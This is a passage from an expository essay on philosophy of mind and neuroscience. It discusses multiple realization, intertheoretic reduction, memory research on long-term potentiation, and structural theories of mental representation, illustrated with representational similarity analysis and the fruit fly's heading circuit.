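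Multiple realization directly threatens type identity, because a kind of mental state can't be the same as a kind of neural state if the mental state sometimes occurs without the neural one. It also blocks the law-by-law derivation at its first step, since an animal could be hungry without being in $N_1$. Token identity is unaffected, because each episode of hunger could still be some physical event, just as every payment is a physical event.

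### Reduction within a species

One reply is to restrict each bridge law to a single species. Laws identifying human hunger with $N_1$ and octopus hunger with $N_2$ would let us derive each species' psychology separately. Temperature also needs separate treatment in different cases. The temperature of an oven with no air in it depends on the radiation inside, not on the energy of molecules, yet few people conclude from this that the reduction of the gas law failed.

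This reply works as long as members of a species are similar enough. If people also differ from one another, through injury or learning, the laws may have to cover smaller and smaller groups, until each law describes one person in one week and is of little use for making predictions about other people.

A defender of reduction might instead combine the narrow laws into a broad one, as in an example from Jaworski: someone is in pain if and only if they have C-fibre firing or Q-fibre firing. In general,

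$$M\leftrightarrow P_1\lor P_2\lor\dots\lor P_n$$

where $M$ is the mental kind, each $P$ is a physical kind that realizes it, and $\lor$ means "or". Fodor's objection is that such a list isn't a kind that a scientific law could be about.

Jaegwon Kim turned this objection against Fodor in 1992. "Jade" refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade that a geologist had tested was jadeite, the tests would be poor evidence about nephrite, so "jade" isn't much use in stating laws. Kim argued that if the list of physical kinds that realize pain can appear in laws, it can serve as one side of a bridge law, and the reduction succeeds. If the list can't appear in laws, neither can pain, since the two cover exactly the same cases. Psychology would then break up into separate sciences of human pain and octopus pain.

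The second half of the dilemma assumes that physically different things have no reason to behave alike. Ned Block replied in 1997 that selection can provide one. Some thermostats contain a strip of metal that bends and others an electronic sensor, but both kinds turn the heating on when the room gets cold, because manufacturers reject the ones that don't. Similarly, evolution removes animals whose hunger doesn't make them eat. Block seems right, but his reply supports fewer general laws than Fodor wanted. Selection gives us reason to expect hungry octopuses to look for food, but much less reason to expect hunger to affect their memory as it affects ours.

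### Finding a real case

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the octopus example depends on sorting mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Human and octopus hunger count as the same mental state if hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food. They are probably different mental states if they are described in as much detail as the two brains.

Neuroscientists often classify brains coarsely. Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century maps of the cortex gave matching areas in different mammals the same number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bechtel and Mundale also stress that researchers use psychological criteria to draw such maps, which makes mental and neural kinds less likely to diverge. This reply is good for mammals but weaker for the octopus, which has no cortex. A neural kind broad enough to cover both might be defined only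 by what it does.

Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger argued that two systems are a genuine case of multiple realization only if they do the same thing in relevantly different ways. The physical difference mustn't merely explain why they do slightly different things. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove corks in the same way, so the difference in metal doesn't matter. A device that pumps air through a needle until the cork rises removes corks differently.

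An experiment on ferrets shows how hard this requirement is to meet. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally deals with sound. By 2000 they had reported that the animals responded to light as something seen. The auditory cortex appeared to be doing the work of visual cortex, but it had also developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does, so it had come to work in much the same way. These cells were arranged in a less orderly way than usual, and the ferrets saw less sharply.

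Multiple realization is easy to accept as a possibility, but clear examples in animals are scarcer than Putnam and Fodor supposed. Artificial networks may be a better place to look, because two of them can learn to solve the same task by different methods.

### Does multiple realization imply dualism?

Shenker (2024), in *Modelling Thought Versus Modelling the Brain*, argues that philosophers who accept multiple realization can't be physicalists, though most of them think they are. Suppose that physical kinds $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ go with pain and $P_4$ does not. Shenker asks what makes this so. If the first three share a physical feature that $P_4$ lacks, pain is that feature, and there is no multiple realization. If they belong together only because some observer reacts to them in the same way, we need an observer for each person's brain, and then another to sort that observer's states.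 If it is a basic fact that they belong together, physics leaves that fact out, and the view is a form of dualism.

One answer is that the three kinds have the same causes and effects. Shenker replies that this does not solve the problem, because something must still make it true that different processes perform the same function, and functions depend on our interests.

Physics contains a counterexample to that reply. Treur (2022), in *How Do Mental Models Actually Exist in the Brain*, takes the example of force from Nagel. Gravity, electric charge and magnetism produce forces in different ways, but a force of a given strength gives a body of a given mass the same acceleration, according to $F = ma$. Physicists group forces by this effect, which doesn't depend on anyone's interest in it. Brain states could belong together for a similar reason.

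Shenker could say that producing a certain acceleration is a shared physical feature, so this is type identity. That may be right, but it gives Putnam and Fodor most of what they wanted. They denied that hungry creatures must share a type of brain state, described in terms of cells and chemicals, but they could accept that hungry creatures share a pattern of causes and effects. Shenker's argument shows that a physicalist must find something physical that unites the cases, but it leaves open how abstract that can be.

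Her argument is stronger against the view that thinking is computation, because one device can count as carrying out many different computations at once. Connections to the senses and muscles rule out some of these computations, but may still leave more than one.

### Kim's functional reduction

Kim also thought Nagel's requirements for reduction were too weak, because they leave the bridge laws unexplained. In 1998 he proposed a model with three steps: defining the mental state by its causes and effects, finding the state that has those causes and effects in a given species, and explaining how it does so.

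Thirst is a good candidate for functional reduction. It is, roughly, a state that results from a lack of water and makes an animal look for water and drink. In 2015 Yuki Oka, Mingyu Ye and Charles Zuker used light to switch on a group of neurons in a small structure deep in the mouse brain that monitors the blood. Mice that had already drunk all they wanted began drinking again at once. Switching on a different group of neurons in the same structure made thirsty mice stop drinking. A full functional reduction would trace the steps from concentrated blood to these neurons, and from the neurons to the movements of drinking.

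This resembles Lewis's causal-role argument and also needs no separate law linking thirst to the firing. An octopus can be thirsty through some other state.

This kind of reduction covers only what the definition in the first step includes. If being thirsty also involves an unpleasant feeling that the definition leaves out, the experiment on mice doesn't reduce that feeling. Kim came to accept this. In 2005 he concluded that beliefs and desires can be reduced in this way but that the felt qualities of experience cannot, except perhaps for the similarities and differences among them.

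### Explaining by mechanism

Neuroscientists often take a system apart, find out what each part does and show how the parts work together, but they rarely derive laws. Weiskopf's *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience* describes this study of parts as the search for mechanisms, which are organised sets of parts and their activities. The explanation is reductive if each element of a psychological model corresponds to a part of the brain that performs that element's function in the model.

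Brain data can help to choose between models of how people sort things into categories. On one model, a person compares a new bird with an average bird, and on another, with particular birds seen before. The two models fit people's answers about equally well. Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love (2013) used each model to calculate how closely each new item should match what the person has stored, and compared the results with brain activity during the task. Weiskopf reports that many people seemed to use stored examples, while a substantial minority seemed to use averages or a mixture.

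The parts of a psychological model may also not correspond to parts of the brain. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, memory for events and memory for one's own life. Weiskopf cites brain-imaging studies by Hana Burianova and colleagues, in which retrieving each kind of memory involved a common network that included the left hippocampus. If every kind of memory needs its own mechanism, this seems to be a reason to doubt that these are three separate kinds.

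The same brain areas might retrieve facts and events through different patterns of activity, just as the same piano strings can produce a waltz or a march depending on the order and timing of the notes. Imaging that shows only which areas are active can't rule this out, so a mechanistic reduction of memory has to describe what the areas do as well as where they are.

### Memory and long-term potentiation

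The best-known attempt at such a reduction concerns consolidation, the process by which a new memory becomes a lasting one. In 1973 Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that a brief burst of rapid stimulation to a pathway in the rabbit's hippocampus strengthened later signals along it for hours, an effect called long-term potentiation (LTP).

A common form of LTP depends on NMDA receptors, molecules on the receiving cell that act as gates. A gate opens fully only if the sending cell releases its chemical signal while the receiving cell is already strongly active. Calcium then flows in and sets off reactions that make the connection more sensitive. For the change to last more than a few hours, the cell usually has to switch on genes and make new proteins.

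Richard Morris and colleagues (1986) tested whether rats need NMDA receptors to learn. They put rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just under the surface. Untreated rats soon learned where to swim. Rats whose brains were infused with a drug that blocks the receptors learned this poorly, although they could still learn to choose between two visible platforms. The same drug prevented LTP in the hippocampus. However, David Bannerman and colleagues (1995) found that rats that had already learned the task in another pool could find a new platform despite the drug. Blocking the receptors may therefore interfere more with learning how to do the task than with storing a location.

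A study of mice by Ted Abel and colleagues (1997) is more closely related to consolidation. They altered the animals' genes to reduce the activity of an enzyme that helps to switch on other genes. LTP in the hippocampus began normally but then faded. The mice were given a shock in a box, and when they returned to it an hour later, they froze in fear as much as ordinary mice do, but a day later they froze much less. The reduced enzyme activity thus damaged the later stage of both LTP and memory but left the early stage intact.

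Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues (2014) changed the strength of connections directly. They used light to stimulate fibres that carry signals about sound to a rat's amygdala, an area involved in fear, and gave the rat a shock at the same time. The rat came to respond to the stimulation with fear. Slow pulses of light that weaken such connections removed the response, and rapid pulses that strengthen them brought it back. This is very good evidence that the strength of these connections affects whether the rat shows this memory.

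John Bickle draws a stronger conclusion from experiments of this kind. He holds that when researchers intervene on molecules and find the expected change in behaviour, the molecules explain the behaviour directly. In his view, psychology helps researchers find out where to look, but its explanations are no longer needed once they have the molecular explanation.

However, LTP also occurs in spinal cord pathways that carry pain signals, where it can make an animal more sensitive to pain. Much the same molecular process can thus contribute to remembering where a platform is or to increased pain, depending on where it occurs. To explain why the rat swims to the north-east corner, one has to say which cells have stronger connections and what those cells respond to. Bickle could correctly reply that wiring is also part of neuroscience, but an explanation that includes the wiring is no longer purely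 molecular.

The experiments support a partial mechanistic reduction of some simple memories. They don't show that memory in general is LTP, and nobody has used them to derive the main laws of human memory, as Nagel's model of reduction requires.

### Treur's account of mental models

A mental model is an internal state whose parts and relations a thinker uses to represent those of something else. Treur reviews studies suggesting that different mental models involve different parts of the brain. For example, reasoning about an abstract order, such as who is taller than whom, involves areas that also process spatial information, while models of other people's feelings involve areas for emotion. Treur concludes that there is probably no single mechanism for all mental models, and that their neural correlates depend on the context, which can be a species, a person or a type of model.

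Suppose someone thinks that rain makes roads wet and that wet roads make cars skid. This model has three elements and two causal relations. In Treur's scheme, a bridge principle links each element $a_i$ to a brain state $b_{i,S}$ in context $S$. Whenever the model contains a relation $R$ among its elements, the brain states must stand in a corresponding relation:

$$T\cup S\models R(b_{1,S},\dots,b_{k,S})$$

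Here $T$ is a neurological theory, and the formula means that $T$ and the description of the context together entail the relation. The brain state for rain must therefore cause the state for wet roads, which must cause the state for skidding. In another person, three different brain states could form the same causal chain.

Treur's proposal is a claim of reduction, made separately for each context. It also implies a homomorphism from the mental model to the brain, because the mapping preserves the model's relations among the brain states. This is weaker than an isomorphism, since the brain states may have relations that the model lacks. Treur doesn't equate any quantities. The proposal isn't a claim of identity either, because the bridge principles could be true even if the mental and neural states were only correlated.

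Treur assumes that each element has only one correlate within a context, and defines contexts narrowly enough to ensure this. Unless researchers fix the contexts in advance, they can deal with any exception by dividing a context in two. The brain studies also fall well short of the scheme, which requires a separate state for each element and evidence of how the states affect one another. The studies identify only areas that are active during a type of reasoning.

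A matching pattern is also not enough to show that something is mental. Treur matches desire, intention, readiness and action in a human to DNA, messenger RNA, an active enzyme and the rate of a reaction in a bacterium choosing its food. Even if the pattern is the same, it would take a further argument to show that the bacterium has desires.

### Requirements for a reduction

People remember longer if they spread out their study. To reduce this law to neuroscience, researchers have to state it precisely enough to derive it, and then find a neural process that could explain it. Enikö Kramár and colleagues (2012) found a candidate in slices of rat hippocampus. A second burst of stimulation added greatly to long-term potentiation (LTP) if it came an hour after the first, but not if it came ten minutes after.

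A bridge law must then connect this to memory, for instance by stating that an animal remembers a place for longer when certain connections are stronger. Researchers need evidence for this law apart from the spacing effect, such as experiments that directly strengthen or weaken those connections. They also have to say whether the law covers rats, people or every animal that learns, and whether it states an identity or a correlation.

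The derivation should predict results beyond those it was built to explain. For example, if the one-hour delay seen in brain slices explains the benefit of spacing lessons, a drug that shortens the delay should also shorten the best interval between lessons.

A reduction must also roughly fit the known facts, or explain why psychologists were mistaken about them. For people, the best gap between two study sessions depends on when they will need the memory. In a 2008 study of more than a thousand people, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues found that the best gap was about a day for a test a week later, and about three weeks for a test nearly a year later. A fixed one-hour delay can't produce that pattern by itself.

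## Shared structure as what makes an internal model about something, 1928 to 2018

Identity, equation, reduction and Köhler's isomorphism all connect mental states with the brain. Even if researchers established one of them, they would still have to explain what makes a brain state stand for something outside the brain, such as a tide or a compass heading. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed an answer in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He thought the brain contains small-scale models of the world, and that a model is any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates.

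One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine. The tide at a port is the sum of several regular rises and falls, which depend on the movements of the moon and the sun. The machine had a pulley for each rise and fall, and gears moved each pulley up and down at the right rate. A wire that ran over all the pulleys added up their movements and drove a pen, which drew the height of the water for months ahead. The machine worked because its parts combined as the parts of the tide do, even though it looked nothing like the sea.

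Craik thought people make predictions in three steps: they translate events into internal symbols, derive further symbols from these, and translate the results back into expectations. In this way, an engineer can find out that a bridge would collapse before anyone builds it. An animal with a model of its surroundings and possible actions could try out several actions in the model and perform only the best one.

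Kelvin decided which part of the tide each pulley in his tide-predicting machine stood for, but nobody made such a decision about neurons. A theory of mental models therefore needs something else to determine what each part of a model stands for, and shared structure was the obvious candidate.

### Reasoning with arrangements

In *Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people understand a description by building an internal model with the same structure as the situation described, and that they reason by reading new facts off the model. On this view, a problem should be harder if the description fits more than one arrangement, because people have to build more than one model.

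For example, someone might hear that the cup is to the right of the plate, the spoon is to the left of the plate, the knife is in front of the spoon and the fork is in front of the plate. Only one arrangement fits, with the spoon, plate and cup in a row from left to right, so the knife is to the left of the fork. If the first statement instead puts the plate to the right of the cup, the spoon could be on either side of the cup, so two arrangements fit. The knife is still to the left of the fork in both.

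A person who reasoned by applying rules to the sentences could ignore the first sentence in each version and would need the same steps for both. Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird reported in 1989 that people gave the right answer more often when only one arrangement was possible. This is some evidence that people reason with arrangements. It doesn't show what in the brain stands for the cup, or whether the things in the brain that stand for objects are themselves arranged from left to right.

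### Second-order isomorphism

In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a way for a representation to share structure with its object without looking like it. They pointed out that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They used the term "second-order isomorphism" for a match between the similarities among things and the similarities among their representations.

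In a first-order isomorphism, by contrast, each representation resembles its own object. *Renewing the respect for similarity* objects that this only postpones the problem, presumably because something in the brain would then have to interpret the resemblance. The neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini, quoted by Jacobson in *Anxiety about the internal*, point out that the representation can't be a copy of its object, since a chair doesn't fit inside a skull. They accept weaker kinds of first-order match. For instance, the map of an image in the visual cortex is small and distorted and gives off no light, but it keeps neighbouring parts of the image next to each other.

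Shepard and Chipman tested their idea on the shapes of 15 US states. People ranked all 105 pairs of states by how similar their shapes were. In one condition they saw only the states' names and had to imagine the shapes, and in the other they saw the outlines. The two sets of rankings were very similar, and both depended on visible properties of the outlines, such as whether the borders were straight or wiggly.

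The experiment compared judgements about imagined shapes with judgements about seen ones, so it provides evidence about two sets of internal states and only indirectly about the shapes on the map. People might also have remembered facts such as "Colorado is a rectangle" and worked out the similarities from those. Either way, their memories preserved a good deal of information about how the shapes compare.

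A year later Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found a match that is harder to explain by remembered facts. They showed people two drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. When the drawings did show the same object, response time increased linearly with the angle between the two views, by about a second for every 60 degrees. Isaac points out that this result shows a correspondence between angle and time without relying on any theory of what the parts of a mental image are. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* adds that Shepard wanted the correspondence to explain why people succeed at the task, an idea that later philosophers made central.

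### Representational similarity analysis

Shepard and Chipman could not measure the internal states themselves. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini extended their approach to brain recordings and computer models in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Comparing a brain with an artificial network normally requires matching neurons to units, and there may be no good way to match them. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the distances between activity patterns in one system with the corresponding distances in the other.

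*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a three-step method for comparing two systems. Researchers first measure the pattern of activity that each item produces in each system. For each system, they then calculate how different each pair of patterns is and put the results in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. Finally, they compare the two tables.

Here is an invented example with four items and four neurons. The numbers are spikes in a fixed period:

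- Cat: 4, 3, 2, 1
- Dog: 4, 3, 1, 2
- Cup: 2, 1, 3, 4
- Jug: 3, 1, 4, 2

A common measure of dissimilarity is the correlation distance, $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between two patterns:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The distance is 0 if two patterns rise and fall together perfectly and 2 if they are exact opposites. Every pattern in the example contains the numbers 1 to 4, and in that case the distance simplifies to the sum of the squared differences divided by 10. Cat and dog differ by 0, 0, 1 and −1, so the squares add up to 2 and the distance is 0.2. Cat and cup differ by 2, 2, −1 and −3, which gives 18 and a distance of 1.8. The full matrix is:

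| | Cat | Dog | Cup | Jug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Cup | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Jug | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Suppose an artificial network with 500 units processes pictures of the same four items, and the same calculation gives the distances below. The numbers in brackets rank the distances from smallest to largest.

| Pair | Neurons | Network | Squared difference in rank |
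|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 0.2 (1) | 0.3 (2) | 1 |
| Cup–jug | 0.6 (2) | 0.1 (1) | 1 |
| Cat–jug | 1.0 (3) | 0.8 (3) | 0 |
| Dog–jug | 1.4 (4) | 0.9 (4) | 0 |
| Dog–cup | 1.6 (5) | 1.3 (6) | 1 |
| Cat–cup | 1.8 (6) | 1.2 (5) | 1 |

The rank correlation for six pairs is 1 minus six times the sum of the last column, divided by $6(6^2-1)$:

$$1-\frac{6\times 4}{210}\approx 0.89$$

So the two systems mostly agree about which items are alike, although one has four neurons and the other 500 units.

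With only four items, high values are easy to get by accident. Swapping the network's labels for cat and dog gives 0.89 again. Labelling its jug "cat", its cup "dog", its dog "cup" and its cat "jug" still gives 0.83. Researchers therefore use many more items and shuffle the labels repeatedly to see how often shuffled labels give a value as high as the original ones.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues did this in 2008 with 92 pictures of animate and inanimate things. They compared brain scans of people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys, both from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The correlation between the two matrices was 0.49. *Representational maps in the brain* notes that the method bridged two species as well as two kinds of measurement. In both species, pictures of animate things tended to produce patterns similar to one another, and so did pictures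 of inanimate things.

The matrix also captures how information is arranged, which can differ between two brain areas that carry the same information. A test for information can miss this difference. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that the retina has all the visual information that any later brain area has. The retinal signal contains an object's category, but in a form that other neurons can't easily use. In the inferior temporal cortex, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is enough to read off the category.

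The result depends on the measure, however. Correlation distance ignores how strongly the neurons respond overall, so two pictures that produced the same pattern at different strengths would count as identical. Researchers who think strength matters need another measure, such as the straight-line distance between activation vectors.

### Meaning as position in a state space

From the 1980s Paul Churchland used the same geometry in a theory of meaning called state-space semantics. A network trained to recognise faces might have 80 hidden units, which lie between its input and its output. Each photograph produces a pattern of activity in these units, which can be represented as a point in an 80-dimensional space. After training, faces fall in one region and other objects in another, and women's and men's faces tend to fall in different parts of the face region. Churchland proposed that a concept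 is a region of this kind, and that its content depends on its distance from other regions.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this can't explain how two people share a concept. If sharing it means having a point in the same place, both people must have the same space, and a space is partly defined by its dimensions. If each dimension is the activity of one neuron, no two people would share any concepts, because no two people have the same neurons. If each dimension instead stands for a property, such as sweetness, the theory assumes that the dimensions already have meanings, although it was supposed to explain meaning.

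Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 with an experiment in which they trained small networks to sort colours into categories, using measurements of the light that coloured samples reflect. The networks received these measurements in different encodings and had different numbers of hidden units, so their activation spaces didn't share dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell measured the distances between activation vectors within each network and correlated these distances across networks, much as representational similarity analysis does. Networks that had learned the task well usually had similar patterns of distances. Churchland adopted this comparison as his answer to Fodor and Lepore.

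It answers the first half of their objection well, because it compares two spaces without matching their dimensions, but it is less good as a theory of content. Laakso and Cottrell paired points in different networks when the same colour sample had produced both. The pairing therefore depended on what caused the activity, and the distances measured only how well the structures matched once the points had been paired. If distances alone are to determine content, they must also determine the pairing.

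### Newman's objection and the ring

The mathematician Max Newman raised this kind of problem in 1928, long before there were networks to compare. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that our perceptions share a structure with their causes, and that structure is all we can know about the physical world. Newman objected that any two collections of the same size can be given the same structure. If he was right, someone who knows only the structure of the physical world knows almost nothing about it.

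For example, we can pair eight coins in a drawer with the eight groups of neurons in the ring, in any order, and call two coins "linked" if their groups are neighbours. The coins then have exactly the structure of the ring, although nothing about them has changed. So if any relation will do, knowing that something has the structure of the ring tells us only that it has eight parts. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he had overlooked this.

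Isaac replies that someone must choose the relations beforehand. This rules out the coins, but it doesn't determine which heading each group in the ring stands for. There are 40,320 ways to pair eight groups with eight headings, and 16 of them keep neighbouring headings on neighbouring groups. North can go with any of the eight groups, northeast must then go with one of the two groups beside it, and those two choices fix the rest. Eight of the 16 mappings run clockwise around the ring and eight anticlockwise.

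If we also require the groups to run clockwise, as the headings do, eight mappings remain. The same group can mean north in one mapping and southeast in another. The structure is the same in all eight, so we can't use it to determine which is right.

An irregular enough structure can settle which of its parts stands for which part of the thing it represents, if we already know what that thing is. Each point on an accurate map of an island with a jagged coast matches only one point on the island, because the island wouldn't fit the map if it were rotated or reflected. But matching structure doesn't determine what the whole represents. A ring of eight groups isn't a lunar calendar just because it has the same structure as the usual eight phases of the moon.

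### Why resemblance is not enough

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a further objection to resemblance in *Languages of Art* (1968). A portrait of the Duke of Wellington may resemble the duke, and the duke then resembles the portrait, but he doesn't represent it. Everything also resembles itself perfectly, yet few things represent themselves. Isomorphism has both features, because the headings are isomorphic to the ring if the ring is isomorphic to the headings, and every structure is isomorphic to itself.

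A homomorphism isn't enough to make one thing represent another, even though it can lose detail and need not hold in both directions. Many things are simplified versions of other things without representing them. For example, a crude copy of a detailed statue may have fewer distinct parts than the original, but that doesn't make it a representation of the original.

Jacobson raises a different problem, which is that similarity comes in degrees, while a belief is either true or false. A commenter on her essay replied that similarity could still give accuracy conditions. A toddler's toy aeroplane is a less accurate model of a particular plane than a hobbyist's is, and how accurate a model has to be depends on its use. This seems right, and perception may well be more or less accurate, like a model, rather than true or false, like a sentence. But the reply works only if something already makes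 that plane the target, because a poor model of one plane may be an excellent model of another.

### Exploited correspondence

Several philosophers have answered these objections by looking at how a system uses its structure. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Robert Cummins separated what a representation matches from its target, the thing the system is using it to represent. An error is a mismatch between the two. If a driver uses an accurate map of Leeds to get around Bradford, the error arises because the map matches Leeds while its target is Bradford.

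Cummins also described a vehicle that steers through a maze without using sensors. A card inside it has a curved slot, and a pin in the slot turns the front wheels. As the vehicle moves, the card moves past the pin. If the curves in the slot match the turns in the maze, the vehicle gets through.

William Ramsey used a similar vehicle in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He thought that anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to say what job it does that makes the word appropriate. He called this the job description challenge and thought that merely responding to something was not such a job. In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito illustrate his point with skin, which darkens in the sun without representing it. The vehicle's slot does have such a job, because it guides the vehicle by standing in for the maze.

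Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that the similarity itself helps to cause success. The vehicle hits the walls if you bend the slot so that it matches the maze less well, and it also crashes if you leave the slot alone and move the walls. The second case is a reply to a possible objection, that only the shape of the slot causes anything and its similarity to the maze is a fact about two objects. The shape of the slot explains how the vehicle moves, but you need both the slot and the maze to explain why it gets through.

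### Shea's conditions

Nicholas Shea developed a detailed version of this idea in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), and philosophers have since applied his version to large language models. He starts from what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably, across a range of inputs and conditions, and tends to produce because they have had good results. That history can be one of natural selection, learning or the system's own survival. For example, catching prey is a task function of a frog, but warming the stone it sits on is not.

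Next, let $V$ be a relation among internal states $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and let $H$ be a relation among things in the world. A function $f$ maps each state to one of the things. There is a structural correspondence if, for every pair,

$$V(v_i,v_j)\ \text{if and only if}\ H(f(v_i),f(v_j))$$

This alone is as cheap as Newman said. Shea adds three conditions:

1. The system's processing is systematically sensitive to $V$. What happens next must depend on whether two states stand in that relation.
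2. The things and the relation $H$ matter for the system's task functions.
3. The correspondence directly explains how the system performs those functions, without relying on some other correspondence to do the explaining.

If all three hold, each state $v_i$ represents $f(v_i)$, and the relation $V$ represents $H$.

The first condition excludes the eight coins, because nothing in the drawer responds to which coins are "linked". It also excludes some correspondences in living things. When a honeybee has found nectar, its dance indicates the nectar's distance and direction, and similar dances indicate flowers that are near each other. But a bee that follows a dance uses it to fly to one place and doesn't compare it with other dances, so it makes no use of the similarities among them. Each dance can still represent a place because it carries useful information about that place.

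Shea's main positive example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places come to activate one another. While the rat is standing still, the cells can fire in sequence as if it were running along a path. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that, in rats about to return to a remembered source of food, these sequences tended to trace the route the rats then took. If rats use the sequences to choose a route, then the links among cells represent which places are next to each other. The findings fit this account, but the experiment only recorded the cells' activity, so something else might have caused both the sequence and the choice.

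Shea's conditions also deal with Goodman's objection. Even if the isomorphism between the rat's cells and the room is symmetric, the rat exploits it in only one direction, by using its cells to get around the room.

### The fly's compass

The heading circuit of the fruit fly is a better test because researchers have changed its activity as well as recorded it. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held flies' heads still under a microscope while the flies walked on a floating ball. A screen around them showed a landmark that moved as they turned. The compass neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, so the researchers could watch the bump of activity move around the ring as the landmark moved around the fly. In darkness, errors in the bump's position built up over time.

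The bump's position had no fixed relation to the landmark. When the landmark was straight ahead, the bump might be at the top of the ring in one fly and on the left in another. Researchers call this difference the offset. The same group of neurons can therefore correspond to different headings in two flies that have the same structure and both keep track of their turns. The different offsets correspond to the eight clockwise mappings, except that a real bump can take many more than eight positions.

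In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to excite neurons at one place on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. The new bump outlasted the light and then moved around the ring much as a natural one does. So the neurons maintain a single bump through their effects on one another, and whether two groups are neighbours affects what happens next, as Shea's first condition requires.

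The second and third conditions require that the fly use its heading. In 2018 Ysabel Giraldo and colleagues switched off the compass neurons in flies steering by an artificial sun. Normal flies can keep the sun at almost any angle, which lets them fly straight in a chosen direction. Without working compass neurons, the flies tended to fly towards the sun instead.

In 2019, Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues used a chemical signal to push the bump around the ring while flies were walking in a steady direction. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to where it had been. The scene had not changed, so the flies were responding to a turn they had not made. This is good evidence that the circuit compares the position of the bump with some stored goal and steers to reduce the difference.

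Together, these experiments show that the fly's heading circuit meets Shea's conditions about as well as anything in neuroscience. Neighbouring groups of neurons correspond to neighbouring headings, the circuit uses that relation to update the bump of activity, and this correspondence explains how a fly returns to its course after turning away.

They also show how the offset affects content. Also in 2019, Kim and colleagues repeatedly moved the bump to a new position while the fly looked at a scene. Afterwards, the scene alone put the bump at the new offset. A given group of neurons now corresponded to a different heading, although its place in the ring was the same. The connections from visual neurons to the ring had probably changed in strength. So the structure of the ring limits the possible mappings between groups of neurons and headings, and links to the world outside the ring determine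 which mapping holds. The links to the fly's own turning determine whether the mapping is clockwise or anticlockwise.

A group of compass neurons therefore does not mean north. At most it means something like "the heading at which this landmark is on my left", and only until the offset changes. The fly may not need even that much to steer. If the goal is a position on the same ring, rotating both the bump and the goal by 90 degrees leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the fly makes the same turn. As long as the fly uses only this difference, its behaviour does not depend on which of the eight clockwise mappings we choose. The ring most clearly represents how far the fly is from its course, and in which direction.

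### Do these structures qualify as representations?

Marco Facchin argued in 2021 that appealing to structure doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge. He used a demanding set of four conditions that Gładziejewski had published in 2016. A structural representation must resemble its target in structure, guide action by means of this resemblance, be usable when the target is absent, and let the system detect its own errors. Facchin argued that some receptors meet all four conditions, although Ramsey thought that receptors don't function as representations. If Facchin is right, the conditions don't distinguish representations from other states.

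Structural resemblance arises easily, even in a simple thermostat. Its metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of the strip's positions matches the order of the temperatures. The strip guides the heating because of this match. Yet it seems to be only a link in a chain of causes, like skin that darkens in the sun.

A thermostat doesn't clearly meet the condition about absent targets, since its strip always responds to the air around it. Facchin had more complicated receptors in mind, but the fly's ring does differ from the thermostat here. In darkness the bump stays in place when the fly stops, and when the fly moves again, the bump's next position depends on its last one. Facchin could answer that the ring is still responding to signals about turning. It is, but its state depends on the sum of many past turns, which no current signal carries. The ring keeps that sum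 by using the order of its groups.

Shea's first condition also helps here, because it requires processing that is sensitive to a relation among states. The heating responds to whether the strip has bent past a certain point, which depends on order, so the thermostat may meet the condition in a very thin sense. The ring uses the relation at every step. I doubt there is a sharp line between the two cases, and it may be better to accept that some thermostats represent temperature in a minimal way than to look for a condition that excludes them all.

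Ramstead and colleagues describe a more general doubt raised by critics of neural representation, who say that scientists have to know what a circuit does before they can say what it represents. If so, the explanation comes from the account of what the circuit does, and talk of content is an optional interpretation. Ramstead and colleagues take a middle position, that such talk is a useful fiction but still captures something real about how an organism copes with its environment.

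The critics are right that the firing of the neurons explains each movement of the fly's legs. Someone who knew every connection in the circuit could predict the turn without mentioning headings. But they couldn't explain why the turn put the fly back on course, or why the same firing would have led it astray if the researchers had shifted the bump just beforehand, because both depend on how the bump relates to the direction the fly is facing. A critic can accept this and still decline to call the bump a representation. The disagreement would then be about what the word requires, since both sides would agree that the fly uses the correspondence and that its success depends on it.

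## Structures found inside trained networks, 2013 to 2026

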